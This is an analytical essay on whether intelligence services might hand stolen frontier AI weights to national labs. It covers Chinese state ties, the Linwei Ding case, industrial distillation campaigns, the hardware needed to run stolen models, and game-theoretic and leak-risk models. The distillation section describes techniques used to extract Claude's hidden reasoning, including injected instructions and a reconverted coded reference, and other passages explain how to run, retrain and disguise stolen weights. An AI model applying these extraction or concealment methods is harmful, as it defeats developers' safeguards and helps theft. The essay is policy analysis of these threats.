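Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has the clearest state funding. Funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in it in 2025. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, saying that its research helped to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Chinese city governments back many start-ups to attract jobs and prestige, so their stakes are weak evidence of ties to the Ministry of State Security.

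Alibaba is one of the main investors in Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The prominent American accusation against Moonshot is that it distilled American models to build Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. An American government advisory said such distillation went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the state ordered it or supplied anything.

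One well-documented channel carries information from Chinese technology companies to the Ministry of State Security, rather than from the ministry to the companies. Since 2021, companies in China have had to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, found that these reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, which could use them for hacking. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, after Alibaba told the American foundation behind Log4j, a widely used piece of software, about a serious flaw without promptly telling the industry ministry.

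Among private companies, hacking contractors are the most used to working with Chinese spies. Files leaked in 2024 from one contractor, i-Soon, showed that it broke into foreign networks for police, state security and military customers. A security company that also builds AI, such as 360, might be an easier first recipient for stolen weights than a lab like DeepSeek. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, has said that China needs its own version of Mythos, Anthropic's most capable hacking model.

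### Why Beijing may not trust the labs with a secret

The strongest evidence of distance between these companies and the state is how closely the state watches them for leaks. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models (carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). According to one of Reuters' sources, officials also discussed making the leak or theft of Chinese AI technology an offence under the national security law. The ministry and the companies did not comment, and it was unclear whether any of these ideas would take effect.

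DeepSeek researchers have also had to hand in their passports, according to press reports cited in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026). In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed espionage and data leaks among the dangers of AI, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

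An intelligence service that fears leaks from a lab's own work would hesitate to give the lab its most sensitive secret. But measures to prevent those leaks may also create the contact between the services and the labs that is missing today. If stealing from a Chinese lab became a national security offence, state security officers would have a routine reason to visit the labs, vet their staff and inspect their computers. They would get to know the people they might one day give stolen weights to.

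Chinese labs have commercial reasons to avoid working with intelligence services. Alibaba has shares listed in New York, and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu also wants American customers, and one of its product directors, Li Zixuan, has said that Americans "just don't accept your API" when a Chinese company offers a model only as a service it controls. Proof that Zhipu worked with an intelligence service would make that distrust much worse. But these foreign ties may weaken if Beijing restricts who can fund AI start-ups, an idea officials also raised at their meetings with the companies.

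### One recipient or several

China has no single national champion in AI. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models, including start-ups, technology giants and a non-profit institute in Beijing. They say state support played a substantial role in this but was not the only cause.

Sharing stolen weights with several of these rivals would raise the chance of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each company had a 10 percent chance of leaking the secret in a given year. One company would have a 90 percent chance of keeping it for the year. If the risks were independent, the chance that five companies would all keep it would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Adding companies raises the chance of a leak at any leak rate above zero.

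If only one company received the weights, the other labs would notice its sudden improvement and want to know why. They could find out by hiring its engineers, who move between Chinese labs much as engineers do in California. Insiders also speak publicly about their labs. In July 2025, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models posted a long account accusing colleagues of passing off an Alibaba model as their own, which Huawei's lab denied. The accusation spread around the world within days, although the dispute didn't involve spies.

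A merged national project might employ as many people, but the state could screen them all, restrict their travel and keep them from joining a competitor. No rival lab would be left to complain, and no private shareholders would ask where the new model came from. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks China may move towards nationalisation because its computing power is scattered. All Chinese organisations together have about a fifth as much as Google, by one estimate he cites. He adds that researchers in a nationalised industry could tell the intelligence services what to steal. That would recreate the Soviet shopping list, with requests coming from people who could use a stolen model at once.

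### The case of Linwei Ding

American prosecutors won their first conviction for AI-related economic espionage in January 2026, and a judge overturned it in August. The defendant, Linwei Ding, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* counts 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They would help someone build a data centre for training models, but the charges did not involve any model's weights.

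While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and meant to help two state-controlled entities with computing and chips. A jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

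Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, had already ruled that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported, but prosecutors still failed to prove that Ding had the required intent or knowledge. His uploads ended in April 2023, and the evidence that he was interested in working with state bodies dated from that September or later. Chhabria also saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's ruling that, by late 2023, Ding merely seemed to want to "make money off the Chinese government".

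The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year. He is appealing the convictions, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, a start-up programme that had invested in it, and three related entities. China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

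Mahmood's paper, which came out between the verdict and the acquittal, describes Ding as collaborating with Chinese intelligence officers. The trial record does not support that. It shows that he stole for his own company and later looked to the state as a customer and sponsor. The case is therefore poor evidence that a Chinese intelligence service passes technology to AI companies, though it suggests that some founders would need little persuading to accept such technology.

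### Russia and France

Russia has an intelligence service suited to stealing model weights, but its AI companies are weaker. Its foreign intelligence law lists supporting the country's scientific and technical progress as an aim of intelligence work, and the foreign intelligence service, the SVR, inherited the KGB's experience of stealing technology on request. The state owns just over half of Sber, the country's largest bank and the maker of the GigaChat models, so a transfer to Sber would stay largely within the state, as such transfers did in East Germany. Sber has also published large models for download. Yandex, the main private competitor, belongs to Russian investors who bought it from its Dutch parent in 2024.

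Both companies could probably get a stolen model running, though sanctions make it hard for them to buy enough advanced chips to serve it widely. Yandex has already built one of its own models from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. Since Russian companies can build on good Chinese models openly and for free, stolen weights would have to be considerably better to be worth the trouble.

France, an American ally, also has a plausible recipient in Mistral, a private Paris company that makes some of the best open-weight models outside China. The French armed forces ministry signed an agreement in 2025 to use Mistral's technology. French intelligence has stolen for industry before. Pierre Marion, who led the foreign service in the early 1980s, later said publicly he had set up a unit to spy on foreign companies, including American ones. But Mistral has American investors and customers, and France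 relies on the United States for much of its own intelligence. Passing stolen American weights to Mistral would risk both relationships, and in most cases the company could pay to use the same model.

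## What could a company do with stolen weights that it cannot do already?

With the full weights of a frontier model, a company could run the model, retrain it and sell it under a new name without paying for the original training. But Chinese companies already gain some of these benefits by questioning American models through ordinary accounts. How much a theft would add depends on what the state hands over and how much a company can gain by questioning alone.

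### What the service could hand over

The complete weights file is the most useful thing for a company to receive and the hardest to hide. The company could train away the model's refusals, improve its Chinese, shrink it so that it costs less to run, or use it to train another model.

The company would also have to tell many people, perhaps a few dozen, that the model was stolen. Some engineers would fit the model to the company's chips, others would retrain it, and somebody would have to explain why scarce machines were in use. Hiding the theft from them would be hard, because nobody at the company would have trained the original model, and it might well answer "Claude" when asked its name. Any model the company made by adjusting the stolen weights would have weights numerically related to the owner's, and the owner could check for that relationship if the company published the new weights.

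The service could instead keep the file on its own machines and let the company send questions to this sealed copy. The company would get answers to train on, a grader for its own model's work and an assistant for its engineers. Chinese labs already seem to value that last use. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and to research new model designs. The company would have to rely on the service to retrain the sealed copy or look inside it, and the service would need its own chips and engineers. But only a handful of managers would have to know the truth, because everyone else could believe they were using a state-built model or a resold account. The company's product would show the same signs as any distilled model, such as borrowed turns of phrase.

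A service that didn't want to give the company access to the stolen model could use it to write training data and hand over only that data. Training for the open American model Olmo 3 included example answers totaling about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 20,000 tokens a second, an assumed but plausible speed, the service's machines would produce that much in about 12 days.

Perhaps nobody at the company would need to know where such data came from. Anthropic found that Chinese labs buy transcripts of other people's conversations with American models from resellers, so an intelligence service could pass its data off as more of these transcripts. Anyone who later noticed Claude's habits in the company's model would suspect fake accounts rather than espionage.

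The difficulty would be knowing what to ask the stolen model. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helped build Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that good questions are often the hardest part of such a dataset to get, and that the strongest model is often not the best one to learn from. A service working alone could easily produce billions of tokens that the company had no use for. To avoid this, it would need requests from the company's researchers, much as Soviet designers told the VPK what they wanted, so more people would have to know about the stolen model.

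The least revealing transfer would be advice alone, without the model or any data. The service would study the stolen file, and any documents taken with it, and tell the company how the owner had designed and trained the model. This could help the company a lot by showing it which experiments to skip. MiniMax and Zhipu, for example, spend much more on computing for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The company would still have to train its own model, which might take three months, while the owner moved further ahead.

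Two or three senior researchers could receive the advice and present it as their own idea or as gossip. The finished model would carry no clear trace of it, because researchers do rebuild rivals' work from hints. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

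### What it takes to run a stolen model

Engineers can't use a file of weights without inference software, which loads the weights onto chips and runs the model's calculations in the right order. The shapes of the tables in the file reveal much of the model's design, but not some details, such as how the model keeps track of word order. Engineers also need the tokenizer, the dictionary that turns text into numbers for the model. They could work out some of the missing pieces by trial and error, since a wrong guess usually produces gibberish, but a careful thief would take the software too.

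The next requirement is memory. A model's parameters are the individual numbers that make up its weights, and the space they take up is easy to estimate:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Leading American developers keep the sizes of their models secret, so this example assumes the stolen model has two trillion parameters. In a 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights take up 4 terabytes. Engineers can save space by rounding the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, though this usually reduces quality somewhat. The table shows the minimum number of Nvidia H200 chips (141 gigabytes of memory each) or Huawei Ascend 910C chips (128 gigabytes each) needed to hold the weights.

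| Format | Bytes per parameter | Size of weights | H200 chips | Ascend 910C chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 4 TB | 29 | 32 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 2 TB | 15 | 16 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 1 TB | 8 | 8 |

These are minimums. A real installation might use twice as many chips, because they also need memory for the conversations in progress. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use a different fraction.

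Any serious AI company owns a few dozen chips. Retraining the whole model takes more, because a common method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights, the planned changes to them and a running record of earlier changes. A model with two trillion parameters would need 32 terabytes, or at least 227 H200s. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on.

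Moving a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's takes extra work. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei has its own, called CANN. Engineers would have to replace the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, then check that the model still gave the same answers. They would also have to convert the weights if these were stored in a format the Huawei chip didn't support. Anthropic runs Claude partly on chips designed by Google and Amazon, so the stolen software might not be written for Nvidia's chips. But Huawei has run DeepSeek's R1 model, with 671 billion parameters, on its 910C chip, and a team with that experience could probably adapt a stolen model within weeks or a few months.

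Serving the model to millions of customers would be much harder than getting it to run. A US Federal Reserve analysis, cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), put 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in the United States and 14 percent in China. Lv and Zhang's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* reports that Zhipu called for help in February 2026 with a shortage of computing resources. A company in that position would have to take chips from its own models to serve a stolen one.

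Chinese labs do have ways to use Nvidia's best chips. Just Security lists smuggling, cloud services in third countries and data centres in Southeast Asia, and reports that a senior American official believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips. A company could also run a stolen model on rented foreign machines, though keeping a state secret there would be risky.

Stolen weights would give a company a finished model but not the means to make the next one, even if it had enough chips. The weights are the result of training and don't include the text and practice tasks the owner used, the order in which it used them, or the experiments that failed.

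The model would also go out of date quickly. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a US House committee, Mahmood (2026) put Chinese AI about seven months behind American AI. If a service stole a model on the day of its release and the company took three months to adapt it, the company would have about four months before Chinese rivals caught up by ordinary means. A model stolen well before its release would stay valuable for longer.

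### Does distillation make theft unnecessary?

A company has little reason to involve spies if it can copy a model's abilities by asking it questions. American developers and officials say that Chinese companies do this on an enormous scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three of them of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

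In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). By September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot for May to July alone.

Much of the effort went into obtaining Claude's reasoning. Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this text is excellent material for training an imitator, so American developers usually hide it from users. Alibaba allegedly added an instruction to each question that made Claude repeat its reasoning in the answer. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its raw reasoning, and Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to convert it back into text. One lab tried more than 12,000 requests,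 each with a different trick, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

On September 8, the American government backed these accusations. The National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). The agencies allege that these companies spread their requests over many accounts and cloud providers, switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one, and shared premium subscriptions among teams. They also allege heavy use of "transfer stations", resellers that forward requests to American models and hide who sent them. Uren reports that Chinese customers of this grey market pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official prices, partly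 because some resellers also sell the customers' conversations as training data.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak because heavy use shows that the companies found the answers worth collecting, but not how much their models improved.

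Some of the advisory's dates also conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 first came out in January 2025. DeepSeek released later versions of its models, so the conflict may be careless drafting rather than a false accusation, but it makes the advisory harder to rely on.

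China's foreign ministry urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In July the commerce ministry had called such accusations a double standard because American companies distil too, according to CSET.

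A White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot's clearest defence came from an employee, Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The timing is a good point, and Lambert also thinks that, given the dates, Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. But the point is slightly weaker than it looks, because Uren describes the July access to Fable 5 as "restored" after the American government lifted export controls, which implies that some customers had used it earlier. The argument also doesn't cover older models, such as the Opus models that received most of the customer requests Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed to Claude.

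Lambert doubts that distillation explains much of China's progress. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimated that the exchanges attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot in February held 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to improve a model meaningfully, but he wouldn't call it a crucial factor. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference, and warned that training on another model's answers can unexpectedly make a model worse.

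His main reason is that the best models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, so a company can't use Claude's instead. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra makes the same argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He thinks answers copied from another model mostly give the new one a good start before reinforcement learning begins. They aren't strictly necessary even for that, since DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any such examples.

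Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, sees distillation as a shortcut for companies that lack good training data. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he argued that independent labs such as DeepSeek needed it far more than labs inside big technology companies, and noted that Anthropic had not caught any big company's lab doing it. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of distillation, which weakens his argument. Xu may still be right that Alibaba could manage without distillation, but the company apparently found it worth doing on a larger scale than anyone else.

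Mahmood argues that Chinese AI is largely built on distillation, and cites how consistently Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones. He says copying would naturally produce such a steady gap, while independent work probably wouldn't. Epoch AI offers another explanation, which is that the gap in computing power has also stayed about the same. The steady lag therefore can't settle how much Chinese AI depends on distillation.

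Most participants in this dispute have a stake in it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favours strict limits on chip exports to China, while Lambert and Millidge have both trained models on other models' outputs. Epoch AI, whose estimate falls between the two sides, guesses that distillation lets a company match a model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, which is a large saving but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, but its estimate seems the most reasonable reading of that evidence.

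### What holding the weights adds

If the sceptics are right about distillation, stolen weights are worth more, because they already include the results of the owner's reinforcement learning. The company could use the model as it is instead of training an imitation, which usually performs worse. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions. When DeepSeek distilled it into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, the largest scored 62.1 percent and the smallest 33.8 percent.

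A company that did want to train its own model would learn more from each answer. Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give Canberra 97 percent and Sydney 2 percent. Someone who questions the model through an account typically sees only "Canberra", while someone with the weights can see the whole list. The two kinds of training minimise different quantities:

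from the text alone: −log q(w)

from the full probabilities: Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p is the probability the stolen model assigns to a token, and q is the probability the new model assigns to it. The token that appeared in the answer is w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Training on the text just raises the probability of Canberra. With the full list of probabilities, the new model also learns that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Paris.

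The probabilities would also help with the problem that Lambert and Millidge raise. The new model could write its own attempt at a task, and the stolen model could then calculate the probability it would have given each token. The attempts would come from the model in training, as they should, but it would get detailed corrections instead of a single verdict at the end. Lambert thinks leading developers increasingly depend on a form of this method. One obstacle is that the two models may divide text into different tokens, so their lists of tokens don't match. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, describes ways around this, including training the new model to imitate the other model's activations, the numbers it calculates in its inner layers on the way to an answer. Outsiders who use a model through an account never see these numbers.

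The company could also read the model's reasoning in full without any tricks, and could trust that the developer hadn't altered it. The three American agencies advised developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. A developer can't do that to a copy it doesn't control, nor can it ban the user or limit the number of questions.

But the company or the service would have to supply the computing power to run the stolen weights. Lambert describes distillation through accounts as a shortcut to more compute, because the American developer's chips produce the answers. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert assumes the February ones were, they contained at least 1.5 trillion tokens. Machines that handled 20,000 tokens a second would need more than two years to process that many, or about three months with ten times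 the hardware. A company short of chips might therefore be better off using fake accounts, even if the weights were free.

Accounts also give access to newer models as they come out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A stolen copy is not updated, and the service would have to break in again to get a newer model.

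A company that already distils public models would gain only moderately from stealing one of them, but far more from stealing a model that the owner had kept from the public. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the public. People can occasionally use an account to reach such a model without permission, as contractors did with Mythos Preview, but only until the owner finds out.

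## What would a service and a company risk by sharing stolen weights?

An intelligence service that shares stolen weights with a company may lose its access to the owner's network. If the owner hears about the theft from someone at the company, or notices that the company's models have improved suspiciously fast, it will look for the way in and close it. The service would then be unable to copy the owner's later models. Publishing a model built on the weights would add to this risk, because the owner could run provenance tests, which check statistically whether one model derives from another. The company also takes a risk, since foreign governments could cut it off from chips, customers and investors.

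### When a secret is worth using

Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev of the University of Michigan put the service's problem into mathematical form. In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev consider an attacker who has a way to exploit a target's computers, which they call a resource, and who decides each year whether to use it. Using the resource brings a gain now but may alert the target. Waiting saves it for a more important occasion, but the target may fix the weakness in the meantime. The decision depends on five quantities:

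- The stakes, s, are what the attacker would gain by using the resource now. The attacker knows today's stakes but only the odds of future ones.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it.
- The discount factor, w, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today, typically about 0.9.
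- The value, V, is what a working resource is worth to the attacker, counting all its future uses.

Using the resource now is worth s + wSV, which is today's gain plus the discounted value of a resource that may survive. Waiting is worth wPV. The attacker should therefore use the resource when s + wSV is greater than wPV, which rearranges to:

s > wV(P − S)

V depends on how choosy the attacker plans to be. If T is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker will act, and G is the average gain when it does, then:

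V = Pr(s ≥ T) · G / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) · w(P − S)]

The best plan is to choose the T that makes V largest. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6.

For stolen weights, "using" the resource means sharing it with a company. Suppose an employee of the owner copied one model for the service and then left, so the service has no way to get another. Now suppose instead that the service has hidden access to the owner's network and can copy each new model as it appears. The table applies the formula to both situations, with w = 0.9. The probabilities are illustrative.

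| | One-off copy | Lasting access |
|---|---|---|
| Still useful next year if kept secret (P) | 20% | 90% |
| Still useful next year if shared (S) | 10% | 20% |
| Value of holding it (V) | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Share if the stakes exceed | 0.3 | 3.1 |

A service with a one-off copy should share it on any roll of the die, but one with lasting access should wait for a 4, 5 or 6.

The main reason for the difference is that weights go out of date quickly. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, so a stolen model kept secret for a year will probably have lost most of its advantage, and the service gains little by protecting it. Access to the network stays valuable for longer because it keeps yielding new models, each probably better than the last.

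The service has more reason to wait if a few occasions matter far more than the rest, as Axelrod and Iliev think is normal in international affairs. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same lasting access is worth 20. The service should then share only when the stakes exceed 12.6, so it would wait for a 16 or a 32. Stakes that high might come with a war, or with the arrival of a model that could do most of the work of AI research.

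If the service gave the company only advice about how the owner trained its model, the access might have an 80 percent chance of lasting the year instead of 20 percent. With the original die, the minimum stakes would fall from 3.1 to about 1.1. So a cautious service might share advice or training data routinely and the weights only in an emergency.

A lab that announced a major security upgrade might inadvertently prompt a thief to use the weights it had stolen. If the service thought that even unused access had only a 50 percent chance of lasting the year undetected, the minimum stakes would fall to about 1.2.

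There is little data on these probabilities. Axelrod and Iliev cite research finding that attacks using zero-days lasted 312 days on average. They also cite a finding that outsiders independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in two popular browsers within three years. If these findings hold, a good flaw could last for years if kept unused, but less than a year once in use. The figures are more than a decade old, though, and AI tools that search for flaws have probably shortened both periods.

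States don't always wait when, under the formula, they should. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97 percent of the world's rare earth exports, stopped exporting the minerals, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines and factories outside China. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China used up a powerful and long-lasting threat over something fairly minor.

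They were also puzzled that the Chinese army spied on foreign companies so often, even though the stakes were modest and its victims frequently caught it. They suggest that the army expected its methods to stop working soon, or expected many victims to take years to notice. A service with either expectation would share stolen weights more readily than the table implies.

The formula also treats the state as a single decision maker, but the company would get most of the benefit from sharing, while the service would lose its access if something went wrong. The service therefore has reason to refuse even when sharing would help the country. A political leader could overrule it, but only if the leader knew the weights existed. The leader would also have to consider the diplomatic consequences, since giving the weights to a company would clearly breach the 2015 pledge between the United States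 and China.

### How long can a group keep quiet?

Every person who learns about the theft could reveal it. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to put a number on this risk. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), Grimes set out to show that a faked moon landing, for instance, would have involved so many people that someone would have exposed it by now. He assumed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance of leaking it each year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. The probability that the secret comes out within t years is then:

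L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N is the number of people who know, and p is each person's chance of leaking in a year. The quantity φ is the chance that at least one of them leaks in a year, and Grimes uses it as the yearly rate of exposure.

He estimated p from three American secrets that did come out:

- Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, a programme that collected internet users' data, after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as people who knew.
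- In the Tuskegee study, government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Grimes counted 6,700 people and 25 years.
- The FBI's forensic laboratory produced misleading evidence for years before one of its own scientists exposed the problem. Grimes counted 500 people and six years.

The lowest estimate of p came from PRISM, at about 4 in a million per person per year. The highest came from the FBI laboratory, at 245 in a million. Applied to stolen weights over three years, these give:

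| People who know | Risk at the lowest p | Risk at the highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06% | 3.6% |
| 5,000 | 5.9% | 88% |

One company might need roughly 50 people to run and retrain a stolen model. A merged national project in which all the engineers knew what they were working on would involve closer to 5,000. Even at the higher leak rate, a group of 50 would probably keep the secret for longer than the model stayed valuable.

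The paper contained a mathematical error, though it doesn't affect this table. Three days after publication, the commenter nmrqip pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that some of the curves eventually went down, which would mean an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes had used a formula for a constant leak rate in cases where the number of people who knew shrank over time. His *Correction* (2016) replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time, which is the same when the number of people stays constant.

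A more basic weakness is that p comes from three cases, and one estimate is about 60 times another. Responding to complaints about this, the journal's editor said that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest for his conclusions. Using the lowest makes sense for showing that a huge conspiracy would fail, but it's less helpful to a spy who wants to know whether a small one would succeed.

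The most thorough critique is by the philosopher Kurtis Hagen, who objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. This would make Grimes's estimates of p too high. Hagen also thinks Grimes was wrong to count an institution's whole staff when far fewer people knew the secret, which would make p too low. If only 1,000 of the 30,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a p about 30 times as high. It's hard to say which error is bigger.

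Some people are also much better at keeping secrets than others. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the American military and the CIA in the 1960s, who thought professional secret-keepers were far more reliable than political operatives. A service's own officers would be professional secret-keepers, but the AI engineers at a private company mostly wouldn't. They change jobs, talk to friends at other labs and have never had to lie about their work.

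Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, also points out that a secret may only need to last until the plan has worked. For a company, that could be under a year, because by then its rivals will have caught up with the stolen model. The service needs secrecy for as long as it wants to keep copying new models. The company therefore has less reason to be careful than the service would like.

Grimes left out discovery by outsiders, which is the biggest problem with applying his figures here. American and allied spies look for stolen technology, and they could read the company's email or pay one engineer rather than rely on a whistleblower willing to go to the newspapers. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* applies an idea from the philosopher Charles Pigden to Snowden. Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when betraying it brings large rewards and only minor drawbacks. Snowden had to flee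 his country, but a paid informant can stay anonymous.

If foreign spies have a 5 percent chance each year of learning the secret, they have about a 14 percent chance over three years. Including the risk of leaks by the insiders themselves, in a group of 50, brings the total to between 14 and 17 percent. The 5 percent is a guess, but for a major espionage target, any plausible figure would be larger than the risk that one of 50 people talks. Vetrov by himself revealed much of the Soviet Union's system for stealing technology.

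The service might not find out that the theft was no longer secret. The American government could quietly tell the weights' owner, who could leave the intruders in place, watch them, and give them something else to steal.

### Could the owner sabotage what the thieves take?

The United States did this to the Soviet Union using Vetrov's documents. In January 1982, Weiss proposed that the CIA supply some items on the Soviet shopping list, altered to look genuine but fail later. William Casey, the CIA's director, liked the idea, and President Reagan was enthusiastic.

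Weiss wrote in a CIA journal that altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines in a gas pipeline. He also wrote that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and that the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss was describing his own operation and had every reason to make it sound successful, but he was in a position to know that it took place.

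Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had worked with Weiss, told a more dramatic story in a 2004 memoir. He wrote that the CIA had tampered with control software that the KGB stole from a Canadian company. According to Reed, the software later raised the pressure in a Siberian pipeline far beyond what its joints could take, and caused "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space".

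Nobody has produced good evidence for this explosion. Weiss mentions turbines but not sabotaged software or an explosion. The National Security Archive, an American group that obtains secret government documents, retold Reed's story on its blog, Unredacted. The post, *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), acknowledges that the group had found no official records to support the story.

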